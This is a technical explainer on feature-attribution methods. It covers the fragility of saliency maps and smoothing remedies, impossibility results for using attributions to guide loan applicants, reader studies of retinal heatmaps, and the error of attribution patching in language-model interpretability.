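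The limit applies to the unit's argument t, which can change much more than any single pixel does. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that if an attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, t changes by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For 150,528 equal weights whose squares sum to 1, that sum is 388. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 then changes t by 3.9, enough to take a softplus unit with k = 10 from almost off to almost fully on.

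Dombrowski and colleagues found that a k of around 1 worked well. They computed the maps with the softplus network and the predictions with the original network. Lowering k made the maps for the manipulated photographs resemble those of the unaltered photographs again. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also much less successful.

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, has an effect similar to replacing ReLU with softplus, and for a single unit the two methods can give the same gradient. When noise is added to a ReLU's input t, the average slope is the probability that the noisy input is positive. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 1.8/k, that probability is 1/(1 + exp(−kt)), the slope of softplus with parameter k. For a unit ReLU(w · x) with noise added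 to x, the length of the weight vector w multiplies the noise, so the matching softplus has parameter k/‖w‖.

The equivalence between softplus and SmoothGrad holds only for a single layer, and only when the noise along w is logistic. In a deep network, softplus smooths every unit separately, while SmoothGrad adds noise only at the input. Dombrowski and colleagues report that the resulting maps look similar. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

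Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove a separate bound on SmoothGrad for deep networks in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. If the score's absolute value never exceeds F (F = 1 for a probability), the map changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance the input moves, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so doubling σ cuts the limit to a quarter. They also found that input changes designed to alter the plain gradient of a ResNet-50 considerably altered its integrated gradients too, but had less effect on SmoothGrad. An attacker therefore need not know whether a user will look at the plain gradient or integrated gradients.

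### A stable map of a different network

Using softplus with k = 10 in the two-feature example makes the gradient much steadier.

| a | b | ReLU score | ReLU gradient | Softplus score | Softplus gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 2 | (2, 0) | 1.81 | (0.57, 1.43) |
| 1.03 | 1.01 | 2 | (−1, 3) | 1.82 | (0.35, 1.65) |

The gradient now turns by 10 degrees instead of 108. But at the first point, the softplus gradient ranks b highest, even though a small change in b does not affect the original score there. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the original and softplus gradients, which is about 4.1 at that point. An all-zero map would have a gap of 4, so the smoothed map describes local sensitivity slightly worse than a map with no information.

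The softplus scores also differ from the original score of 2, and such differences can build up over many layers. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured this on ResNet-50 with Imagenette, a ten-class photo dataset. Swapping in a smoother activation after training made the maps almost perfectly stable but reduced accuracy from 77% to 10%, the level of random guessing. A milder setting might reduce accuracy less. As with SmoothGrad, a user can check for this by comparing the smoothed output with the original.

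### Training networks to have stable gradients

If the network is also trained with smooth activations, its plain gradient explains the same model that makes the predictions. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) bases this approach on a simpler bound, which doesn't require the output to stay constant. The gradient changes by at most the length of the path between two inputs times the largest norm along that path of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

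They reduced the Hessian H by training with softplus, by using weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and by penalizing H directly. Weight decay also helps ReLU networks, because smaller weights mean smaller jumps in the gradient at the kinks. Computing all of H takes one backward pass per pixel, so they estimated its squared norm by averaging ‖Hv‖² over random vectors v. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and v gives Hv. On small colour photographs, combining all three methods gave the most stable maps, but the main test used random noise, which is weaker than a deliberate attack.

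Wang and colleagues instead penalised the largest curvature of the training loss, with a formula that uses only the gradients of the logits and the predicted probabilities. The formula accounts for the curvature that softmax adds but not for the kinks. They compared this method, Smooth Surface Regularization, with adversarial training, which trains on images altered to cause errors, and with IG-NORM, which penalises changes in integrated gradients. The last column of the table summarises how much an attack changed the direction of the gradient-times-input map across four attack sizes. For an ordinarily trained network, this value was 0.70.

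| Training method | Training accuracy | Hours per pass through the data | Change in map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth Surface Regularization | 81.2% | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial training | 82.9% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| IG-NORM | 49.5% | 0.44 | 0.12 |

IG-NORM's maps were by far the most stable, but the network misclassified half of its training images. Raising the penalty in Smooth Surface Regularization from 0.3 to 0.9 also reduced training accuracy, from 81% to 62%.

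More recent results conflict on whether stability has to reduce accuracy. Experiments on ResNet-50 by Mehrpanah and colleagues in 2026 suggest that it doesn't. They measure sensitivity as the largest distance an attack could create between two maps scaled to length 1, minus a penalty for changing the output.

| Training method | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Smoother activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
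| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

The penalty made training about four times slower, while the large learning rate added almost no training time. Their explanation is that large training steps keep the weights out of regions where the loss curves sharply. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that this also reduces curvature with respect to the input.

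In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8% on the same set of photographs, and from 90.9% to 80.5% on a set of smaller photographs. Mehrpanah and colleagues' results probably differ largely because their ordinary network was not well tuned for accuracy, since changing only the learning rate raised accuracy by six percentage points. They also trained every network from scratch on small datasets and left larger datasets and pretrained transformers to future work. It therefore seems too early to say that a well-tuned classifier can have stable gradients without losing accuracy.

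Bhusal and colleagues also found that adversarial training made maps steadier under input noise but worse on relative output stability, one of the measures that Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. This measure is based on the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the output, and lower scores are better. On pictures of clothing, the plain gradient's score rose from 11.03 to 13.12 with adversarial training. Blurring an intermediate layer during the training brought it down to 11.77. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the maps change more, because adversarial training can also make the output change less.

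### Whether the fault lies in the map or the model

Ghorbani and colleagues consider the network itself fragile and do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken. The gradient is meant to measure sensitivity at one input, and it does so correctly both before and after the attack. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) similarly accepts that a faithful explanation of an overly sensitive model must be unstable, but adds that an explanation can also be more sensitive than its model.

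*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) treats stability as a requirement for explanations. Without it, one behaviour can have several conflicting explanations, and an evaluator cannot tell which to believe. The paper argues that stability should help researchers find explanations that reflect the model's actual reasoning. But stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation does so, since the ResNet-50 that guessed at random had the most stable maps.

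The two-feature example suggests that whether the instability is a fault of the method depends on what the user takes the map to mean. At (1, 1.01), setting a to zero lowers the score by 2, and setting b to zero lowers it by 3. At (1.03, 1.01), the drops are 2 and 3.03. The effects of removing a feature hardly change, although the gradient goes from (2, 0) to (−1, 3). Both gradients are correct for very small changes, but if the user wants to know how much the score depends on having each feature at all, the instability is a fault of the method, because that quantity is stable.

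This stability is not guaranteed for photographs. An attack that keeps the output for the whole image constant may still change the output for the image with a region removed, which changes that region's apparent effect. Smoothly varying explanations are also not always desirable. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for any measure of usefulness, there is a continuous model for which no attribution can both vary continuously with the input and always point people to a change that would help them.

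## Risk scores used to decide what to change

A lender's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, and an attribution assigns much of that risk to the applicant's existing debt. The applicant wants to know whether paying off some of it would lower the score. An auditor may want to know whether the model uses a feature it should ignore, such as postcode. These are known in the literature as the recourse question and the spurious-feature question. Both concern the model's output at other inputs, so an attribution that only divides up the present score can leave both unanswered.

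### Two models with the same attribution

Let x be the applicant's debt in units of $10,000, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. In model A, the score is simply x. In model B, it rises with slope 2 until x = 0.75 and then falls with slope −2:

f_B(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.75).

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. There is only one feature, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. For B, integrated gradients averages a slope of 2 over the first three quarters of the path and −2 over the last quarter, which gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

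| Debt | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| $10,000 (current) | 1 | 1 |
| $8,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| $5,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $2,500 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Paying off $2,000 lowers the score in model A but raises it in model B. An applicant who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model the lender uses.

The gradient does distinguish them, with a value of 1 for A and −2 for B. It correctly indicates that a small repayment would raise B's score. But for a repayment of $7,500 it predicts a rise of 1.5, when the score falls by 0.5. In model B, repaying helps only once the debt drops below $5,000, and neither the attribution nor the gradient shows that threshold.

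Attribution can also fail to show whether a model uses a spurious feature. Suppose model C rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Every complete method gives debt an attribution of 0, the same as for a model that ignores debt, yet repaying $5,000 would raise C's score by 1. The gradient, −2, does show that C uses debt. But the gradient is 0 for a saturated model, such as one that rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays flat, even though that model uses debt too. So an auditor first has to decide whether "uses the feature" means that the score changes with debt near this applicant or anywhere.

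### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this ambiguity affects a large family of methods, however many features the model has. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, but they need to be linear only for scores that are sums of separate functions, one per feature. For those scores, each feature must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP both meet these conditions. SHAP is a popular method that estimates Shapley values, usually with other people's records as the baseline.

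The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, containing functions that behave differently near the input and compensate for the difference elsewhere. The last condition is that the baseline lies, at least some of the time, outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

The idea of the proof is short. For a score of the form f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), completeness and linearity leave only one possible attribution for feature j:

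Φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)],

where X is a random baseline and E denotes the average. This formula contains the function's value at the input and its average over the baselines, but nothing about its slope near the input. One can therefore give fⱼ any shape near the input and then adjust it farther away until the attribution takes whatever value one wants. The other features' attributions stay the same.

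In the debt example, let the slope be r below x = 0.75 and s above it. The attribution is 0.75r + 0.25s, which equals 1 for every s if r = (4 − s)/3. Model A has s = 1 and model B has s = −2, but s = −20 would also work, with r = 8. Two ReLUs are enough to build any of these models, so neural networks are a rich enough class.

To see why this makes attributions no better than guessing, imagine an adviser who sees only the attributions and must say whether repaying $2,000 would lower the score. The adviser may answer at random, saying yes with probability q when the attribution for debt is 1. Two quantities measure the quality of the advice:

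- The hit rate is the probability of saying yes when the right answer is yes. Statisticians call it sensitivity, which is unrelated to a score's sensitivity to a feature.
- The specificity is the probability of saying no when the right answer is no.

The theorem takes the lowest hit rate and the lowest specificity over all the models in the class. Under model A the right answer is yes, so the hit rate is at most q, the probability of answering yes. Under model B the right answer is no, so the specificity is at most 1 − q. The sum of the two therefore cannot exceed 1. Someone who ignored the attributions and said yes with probability q would achieve 1, while a perfect adviser would achieve 2. Also knowing the model's prediction doesn't help, because both models predict 1.

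### Trained models and repeated queries

An adversary could build model B deliberately, but a lender's training procedure might never produce it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the recourse and spurious-feature questions on models trained on eight datasets. They plotted ROC curves, which show the hit rate and specificity a user would get at every cut-off for the attribution. The curves for integrated gradients and SHAP were often close to the diagonal, which represents random guessing. The paper gives no table of error rates, so these results are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice than of how often it would mislead a lender's customers.

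They recommend instead defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model at the inputs it concerns. For the applicant who can repay $2,000, one more evaluation at x = 0.8 is enough. The output is 0.8 for model A and 1.4 for model B.

Checking whether a feature matters anywhere in a range takes more evaluations. If changing the feature affects the score on at least 5% of the range, an auditor who tries 90 random values will miss the effect with probability at most 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. Random queries could still miss a narrower effect, so they can't prove that a model ignores a feature completely, but they do give the auditor a stated error rate, which the attribution does not. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general guarantee of this kind, and one of their worked examples uses 20,000 evaluations, which would take a little over three minutes at 10 milliseconds each.

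This approach suits risk models because they often have few features. With 20 features and 90 queries for each, it takes 1,800 evaluations, which is about as much computation as integrated gradients with 360 points needs in the worst case. An image with 150,528 inputs would take 13.5 million evaluations. The number also grows quickly when several features are changed together, since ten values for each of five features make 100,000 combinations.

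### What completeness is for

A defender of integrated gradients can reply that the theorem only shows that the method fails to answer a question it was never meant to answer. *Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method*, a post about the internals of neural networks, considers how much of a component's value on one input is due to each component in an earlier layer. Completeness is a natural requirement for dividing up a value in this way. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly classifies methods by the question each one answers.

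*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) supports this separation by showing that no method can always give complete attributions while also giving zero to any feature that makes no difference within some fixed distance of the input. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if a feature is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Far above the threshold, the output is locally flat, so every feature must get zero. But if the baseline is below the threshold, completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1.

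It seems right that an attribution only accounts for the score, but that means it doesn't show the applicant what to change. If a lender sends an applicant a list of the factors that contributed most to a refusal, the applicant will probably read it as a list of things to change.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

Another reply is that the theorem concerns the worst model in the class, so a single awkward pair such as A and B is enough to make a method fail. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, but any average depends on which models one considers likely, and nobody has a representative sample of the models in use. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues more generally that misleading examples don't justify abandoning an explanation method that does more good than harm, but concedes that measuring the balance would require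 a representative sample of real applications.

The same article gives a case where SHAP works. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its value, minus the average of that product. In an additive model, plotting many people's SHAP values against the feature reproduces the feature's curve. With model B and a baseline of 0, applicants with debts of $5,000, $7,500 and $10,000 would get attributions of 1, 1.5 and 1, so the plot would show the fall between $7,500 and $10,000, which can't be seen from a single attribution. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the user has attributions for only one input, whereas making the plot in effect means querying the model repeatedly.

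### Restricting the model

A user can draw conclusions from a single attribution if they know enough about the model beforehand. If the model in the debt example is linear, for instance, an attribution of 1 means the slope is 1 everywhere. If the developer guarantees only that the score never falls as debt rises, the user can rule out model B and be sure that repaying debt will never raise the score, though a small repayment may have no effect.

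A limit on the slope helps less than one might expect. Suppose the score can rise by at most L per unit of debt. After a repayment of δ, the score is at most L(1 − δ), so the repayment is certain to lower the score from 1 only if

L < 1/(1 − δ).

L must be below 1.33 for a repayment of $2,500 and below 1.11 for $1,000. Since the average slope is 1, a guarantee about small repayments requires a model that is almost linear in debt. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) reports that SHAP scores can be unsatisfactory even for Lipschitz models, whose slopes are limited.

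Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a more general account of which restrictions suffice. Their account covers the plain gradient, which the impossibility theorem does not. They start with all the functions the model could be, given its prediction at one input. An explanation may rule some of these out, and they call it informative only if the remaining functions form a less complex set. They measure a set's complexity by how well it can fit random labels at randomly chosen inputs.

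| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1 | Functions with small gradients and low curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees in general | Shallow decision trees |
| Counterfactual (a nearby input with a different decision) | Differentiable functions | Functions with limited slopes |

The gradient fails on differentiable functions because changing a function only in a tiny region around the input can give it any gradient there, without affecting its values at a finite set of other inputs. It fails even if the function must stay within a small distance ε of a linear function, for the same reason that it did not reflect the trend in the triangle-wave example. For polynomials, gradients are informative if the degree and the coefficients are bounded, but not otherwise.

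Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of this kind are "meaningless" unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region. They also find it hard to imagine that such methods would satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. "Meaningless" is too strong for the gradient, which still gives the correct direction for a small enough change. But applicants need to know the effect of larger changes, so the criticism holds for recourse. Certifying a region, as the paper suggests, would help them. If the developer certified that the score falls steadily as debt goes from $10,000 to $7,000, an applicant who owes $10,000 would know that repaying $2,000 lowers the score.

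### A model's use of a feature and the feature's link to the outcome

People who ask about recourse usually want to lower their actual risk as well as their score, but a change that lowers the score may not lower the risk. Suppose a laboratory reading a is a patient's true blood level plus the machine's error, and b is that error, measured on a control sample. A model that computes a − b recovers the true level. With a = 7 and b = 2, the score is 5, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero attributes 7 to a and −2 to b. Raising b would lower the score without making the patient healthier.

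*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) uses the term "suppressors" for variables like b, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model cancel noise in another feature. It lists integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient among the methods that give suppressors nonzero importance, and treats this as a defect. A nonzero importance is the right answer to the auditor's question, because the model does use b. But a doctor would be wrong to take it as evidence that b is linked to the disease.

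An attribution can also fail in the opposite direction. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) points out that features with no influence on a prediction can receive higher SHAP scores than the features with the most influence. An auditor who removed the top-ranked features might then leave the important ones in place.

Correlated features are another problem, because a model can often rely on either of them. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), if one model gives more credit to the first of two interchangeable features, there is an equally accurate model that gives more to the second. In the paper's simulations with features of equal effect, the ranking flipped nearly half the time with both versions of SHAP it tested.

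*Signal or noise?* (2026) found a related instability in networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds all performed well, yet their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Each map may still be correct for its own network, since two accurate networks can compute different functions. A hospital's audit of one version of a model therefore may not apply to the next.

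### Doctors who saw the heatmaps

Doctors may also use an attribution simply as a guide to where to look. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested this with diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Ten ophthalmologists graded the severity of the disease on a five-level scale in 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients. They worked without assistance, with the model's predicted grades, or with those grades plus a heatmap made by integrated gradients. The researchers compared their answers with a reference standard that specialists had settled by adjudication.

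The predicted grades alone made the doctors more accurate. Grades plus heatmaps improved accuracy for patients with retinopathy (P < 0.001) but reduced it for patients without (P = 0.006). The table shows how well the doctors detected moderate or worse disease.

| Assistance | Hit rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

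Most of the gain came from the grades. The heatmap added 1.2 percentage points to the hit rate, well within the study's margin of error, and Sayres and colleagues conclude that it made no difference for most cases. Both kinds of assistance made the doctors more confident but slower, although they sped up with practice, most sharply with heatmaps.

*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an abstract of the same study based on nine readers and 1,804 images, gives a more favourable figure for diseased eyes. Doctors chose the correct grade out of five in 47.5% of those cases unassisted, 56.9% with the model's predicted grades, and 61.5% with heatmaps as well. The model alone was correct in 57.5%. The heatmaps helped most when the model was uncertain, the image was poor, or the eye had signs that doctors often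 miss, such as scars from laser treatment.

It is not clear why heatmaps made doctors less accurate on healthy eyes. A heatmap always has a brightest region, which doctors may have mistaken for a lesion. The study also did not test an uninformative heatmap, such as one from an untrained network, so it can't separate the value of the attributions from the effect of prompting doctors to look longer.

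A later reader study used an interpretable model that adds up evidence from small patches of the image to make its prediction. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), six ophthalmologists screened photographs for retinopathy unaided, then with the model's prediction and confidence, and finally with up to 12 boxes around the patches that contributed most. The researchers warned them that some boxes might contain healthy tissue. The paper reports faster and more accurate screening, but the group was small and included some of its authors.

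Doctors' approval of a heatmap is weaker evidence than their accuracy when using it. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (2026), 21 specialists rated how well the highlighted regions of retinal scans agreed with the model's diagnosis. According to the paper, these ratings reflect clinical plausibility, which a heatmap can have even if the model relied on something else.

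## Attention heads in language models and the error of a first-order estimate

The most reliable way to learn how a risk score responds to a change is to make the change and run the model again. Researchers test a language model's internal components the same way, by replacing one component's activation and measuring how the output changes. A large model has too many components to test one by one, so researchers often estimate all the effects from a single gradient. These estimates can be badly wrong even in models without kinks, because smooth functions can also saturate and curve.

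### Replacing one activation at a time

Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token of the prompt and update it layer by layer. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. An MLP, a small network with one hidden layer of neurons, processes each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to the token vectors, which researchers call the residual stream.

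The indirect-object task is a standard test case. After the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. A natural scalar output is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

Activation patching measures how much one component affects this output. The researcher runs the model on the changed prompt and stores the component's activation. They then run the original prompt, replace the component's activation with the stored one, and let the later layers recompute. If the score falls from 3 to 1, the component's effect is −2.

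The measurement is exact for that pair of prompts, but it lacks the completeness property. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-410M on film-review templates. In two of the model's layers, replacing the vectors at the adjective and the verb moved the output 120% and 122% as far as replacing the whole prompt did. Other parts of the prompt must therefore have moved the output in the opposite direction.

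Each test needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024, so testing every head is practical for a few prompts. Testing every neuron takes far more passes, because each neuron has a separate activation at each token. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such activations for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. At 10 milliseconds per pass, which is unrealistically fast for a model of that size, testing them all would take about 310 days for one pair of prompts.

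Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces all these tests with a first-order estimate. If a component has activation a on the original prompt and a′ on the changed one, then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂s/∂a,

where s is the scalar output and the gradient comes from the original prompt. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component. Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input with the changed prompt's activation as the baseline.

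Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect and then test those at the top with activation patching. This removes components that the estimate overrates, but a component whose estimate is wrongly near zero may rank too low to be tested.

### Smooth functions that still go flat

Many language models use GELU or SiLU where older networks use ReLU. GELU multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and SiLU multiplies t by the sigmoid of t. Unlike ReLU, whose slope at 0 is ambiguous, both are smooth everywhere, so backpropagation returns the correct derivative at every input, up to rounding.

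Both functions still flatten out for negative inputs. At t = −4, GELU is about −0.0001 and its slope is −0.0005. If patching moves t to 2, GELU rises by 1.95, but the first-order estimate is −0.0005 × 6 = −0.003, which has the wrong sign.

Attention saturates more sharply. A head computes a score for each token it can attend to, by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from the other token. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. With only two tokens, the weight on the first depends on the gap g between their scores:

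weight = 1/(1 + exp(−g)).

Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens, and the first token's score is 10 higher than the second's. The first token's attention weight is 0.99995, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score gap is 0.000045. If patching the query changes the gap from 10 to −10, the weight falls to 0.00005, and the head now attends almost entirely to the second token. The first-order estimate of the change in weight is −20 × 0.000045 = −0.0009, but the actual change is nearly −1, about a thousand times larger. A researcher who ranked components by this estimate would probably discard the query as irrelevant.

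### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, avoids this error by computing the attention weights exactly. To estimate a query's effect, it combines the query from the changed prompt with the keys from the original prompt and recalculates the softmax. It then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. If the output rises by 3 for each unit of attention on the first token, the estimate in the example changes from −0.003 to −3. The method still approximates everything after the softmax linearly.

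Keys are a little harder to correct, because each key affects the attention of every later token. In a direct implementation, the computation grows with the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues reduced this to the square. Correcting all the queries and keys then takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, many of the important components that attribution patching had missed were queries and keys that changed the attention weights a lot when patched. This correction accounted for most of the improvement for attention components.

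AtP\* also addresses effects that cancel. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, suppose the whole indirect effect runs through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 5, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.05. The result is (5 + 0 + 10 × 0.05)/11 = 0.5. It matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component no longer disappears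 from the ranking. One backward pass per layer is still far fewer than one test per neuron.

Neither correction guarantees that the ranking includes every important component, so Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the components it left out. The results give a statistical bound on the size of any overlooked effect.

### A weak correlation beside good circuit recovery

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses attribution patching to rank edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. The goal is to recover a circuit, the small part of a network that performs a given task. The paper compares the ranking with circuits that other researchers had worked out largely by hand for three tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the ranking had a larger area under the ROC curve than ACDC, an automated method that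 removes edges by activation patching and takes far more computation.

Yet the estimates were poor. On a task that involves completing Python documentation, the R² between estimated and measured effects was only 0.27. Syed and colleagues infer from the slope of the best-fit line, 0.531, that attribution patching overstates effects about twofold. With a correlation this weak, a few outliers could also produce that slope. Syed and colleagues examined the outliers by gradually moving an edge's activation from its original value to its changed one. The output followed a concave curve, so the slope at the start overstated the total change.

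Both results can hold because recovering a circuit requires only that its edges rank above the others. Suppose 4 of 100 edges belong to the circuit and each has a true effect of 1, while the other 96 have no effect. If the estimates are 5 for one circuit edge, 0.1 for the other three and 0 for the rest, R² is only 0.27, but all four circuit edges still rank above the rest. Such estimates are unreliable for measuring the size of an effect, but they can often provide a short list of edges to test, as long as saturation has not pushed an important edge's estimate to zero.

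The method fails completely for some choices of scalar output. ACDC's developers had recommended the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. It is never negative and is 0 when nothing has changed, so it is at its minimum on the original prompt, and every gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues used task-specific scores instead.

### Adding the second derivative

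Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to estimate the error itself. Let M be the scalar output as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that patching makes. Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. The correction adds the second, which accounts for curvature at the starting point. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L along the way, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6.

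The second-order correction is exact for the score s = ab, where gradient times input gave twice the right total. Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 2 are the two entries of one component's activation, and patching sets both to 0. The first-order estimate of the change in s is −0.4. The second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−0.1) × (−2) = 0.2, and adding it gives the true change of −0.2.

The correction needs only the product Hδ, not the whole matrix, and this takes one more backward pass.

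Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|),

the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. In the product example it is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A high score indicates an unreliable estimate, despite the name. They suggest flagging components with scores above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this flagged 40% of the attention heads and neurons tested. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

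When δ is large, the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the rest of the path. The multi-step version therefore divides δ into K equal steps and applies the second-order formula at the start of each. This lowers the bound on the remainder by a factor of K², so five steps lower it by a factor of 25.

The two-token softmax shows how these tools behave for a large change. In each row of this table, the score gap moves by −20.

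| Starting gap | Actual change in weight | First-order estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.00 | −0.0009 | −0.01 | −0.86 | 10 |
| 2 | −0.88 | −2.1 | −18 | −0.83 | 7.6 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −5 | −5 | −0.93 | 0 |

From a gap of 10, the reliability score correctly flags the estimate as unreliable, but one correction step recovers only 1% of the change, because the curvature is also close to zero where softmax is saturated. From a gap of 2, one step makes the estimate much worse. From a gap of 0, the slope is at its steepest and the curvature is exactly zero, so the reliability score doesn't flag the estimate, even though it is ten times too large. Five steps improve the estimate in every row, but in the last row it is still almost twice the true change.

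### Results on the indirect-object task

Zhang and Wang measured accuracy on the five attention heads with the largest true effects for each prompt. They averaged the absolute errors and expressed the result as a percentage of the range of true effects. Their scalar output was the log-probability of the correct name.

| Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
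| GPT-2 Small | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

In Pythia-410M, the error more than doubled with one step. Zhang and Wang attribute this to activation changes too large for a quadratic approximation, as in the second row of the softmax table. With five steps, the error was slightly lower than that of plain attribution patching.

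The gains were also small when models had to complete a factual statement after a random word had replaced one token of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error from 53.19% to 48.69%.

Curvature may not explain the remaining error. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients along a path that changes one head's activation while keeping the others fixed. By completeness, the exact integral equals the head's measured effect, so the error should approach zero as the number of points grows. In Pythia-410M, the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. Zhang and Wang do not explain this result. Either the output changes too abruptly along the path for 35 points to capture, or the measured effects differ from the path integrals for some other reason.

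The correction made less difference to rankings, which were already good. Attribution patching's top 20 included 95% of the 20 heads with the largest true effects in GPT-2 Small, and the one-step correction's top 20 included all of them. One head that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 had already flagged it.

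### The cost of correcting the estimate

Zhang and Wang stress that integrated gradients becomes impractical in larger models if each head has its own path. For Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 heads and 10 points per path require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which they estimate would take about 25 GPU-days per task. They report that the one-step correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours.

Exact activation patching is a more relevant comparison. It needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, a tenth as many as integrated gradients, and no backward passes. If 10,240 forward and 10,240 backward passes take 25 GPU-days, exact patching should take less than 60 GPU-hours. The correction may still be faster, but its advantage over exact patching is much smaller than its advantage over integrated gradients.

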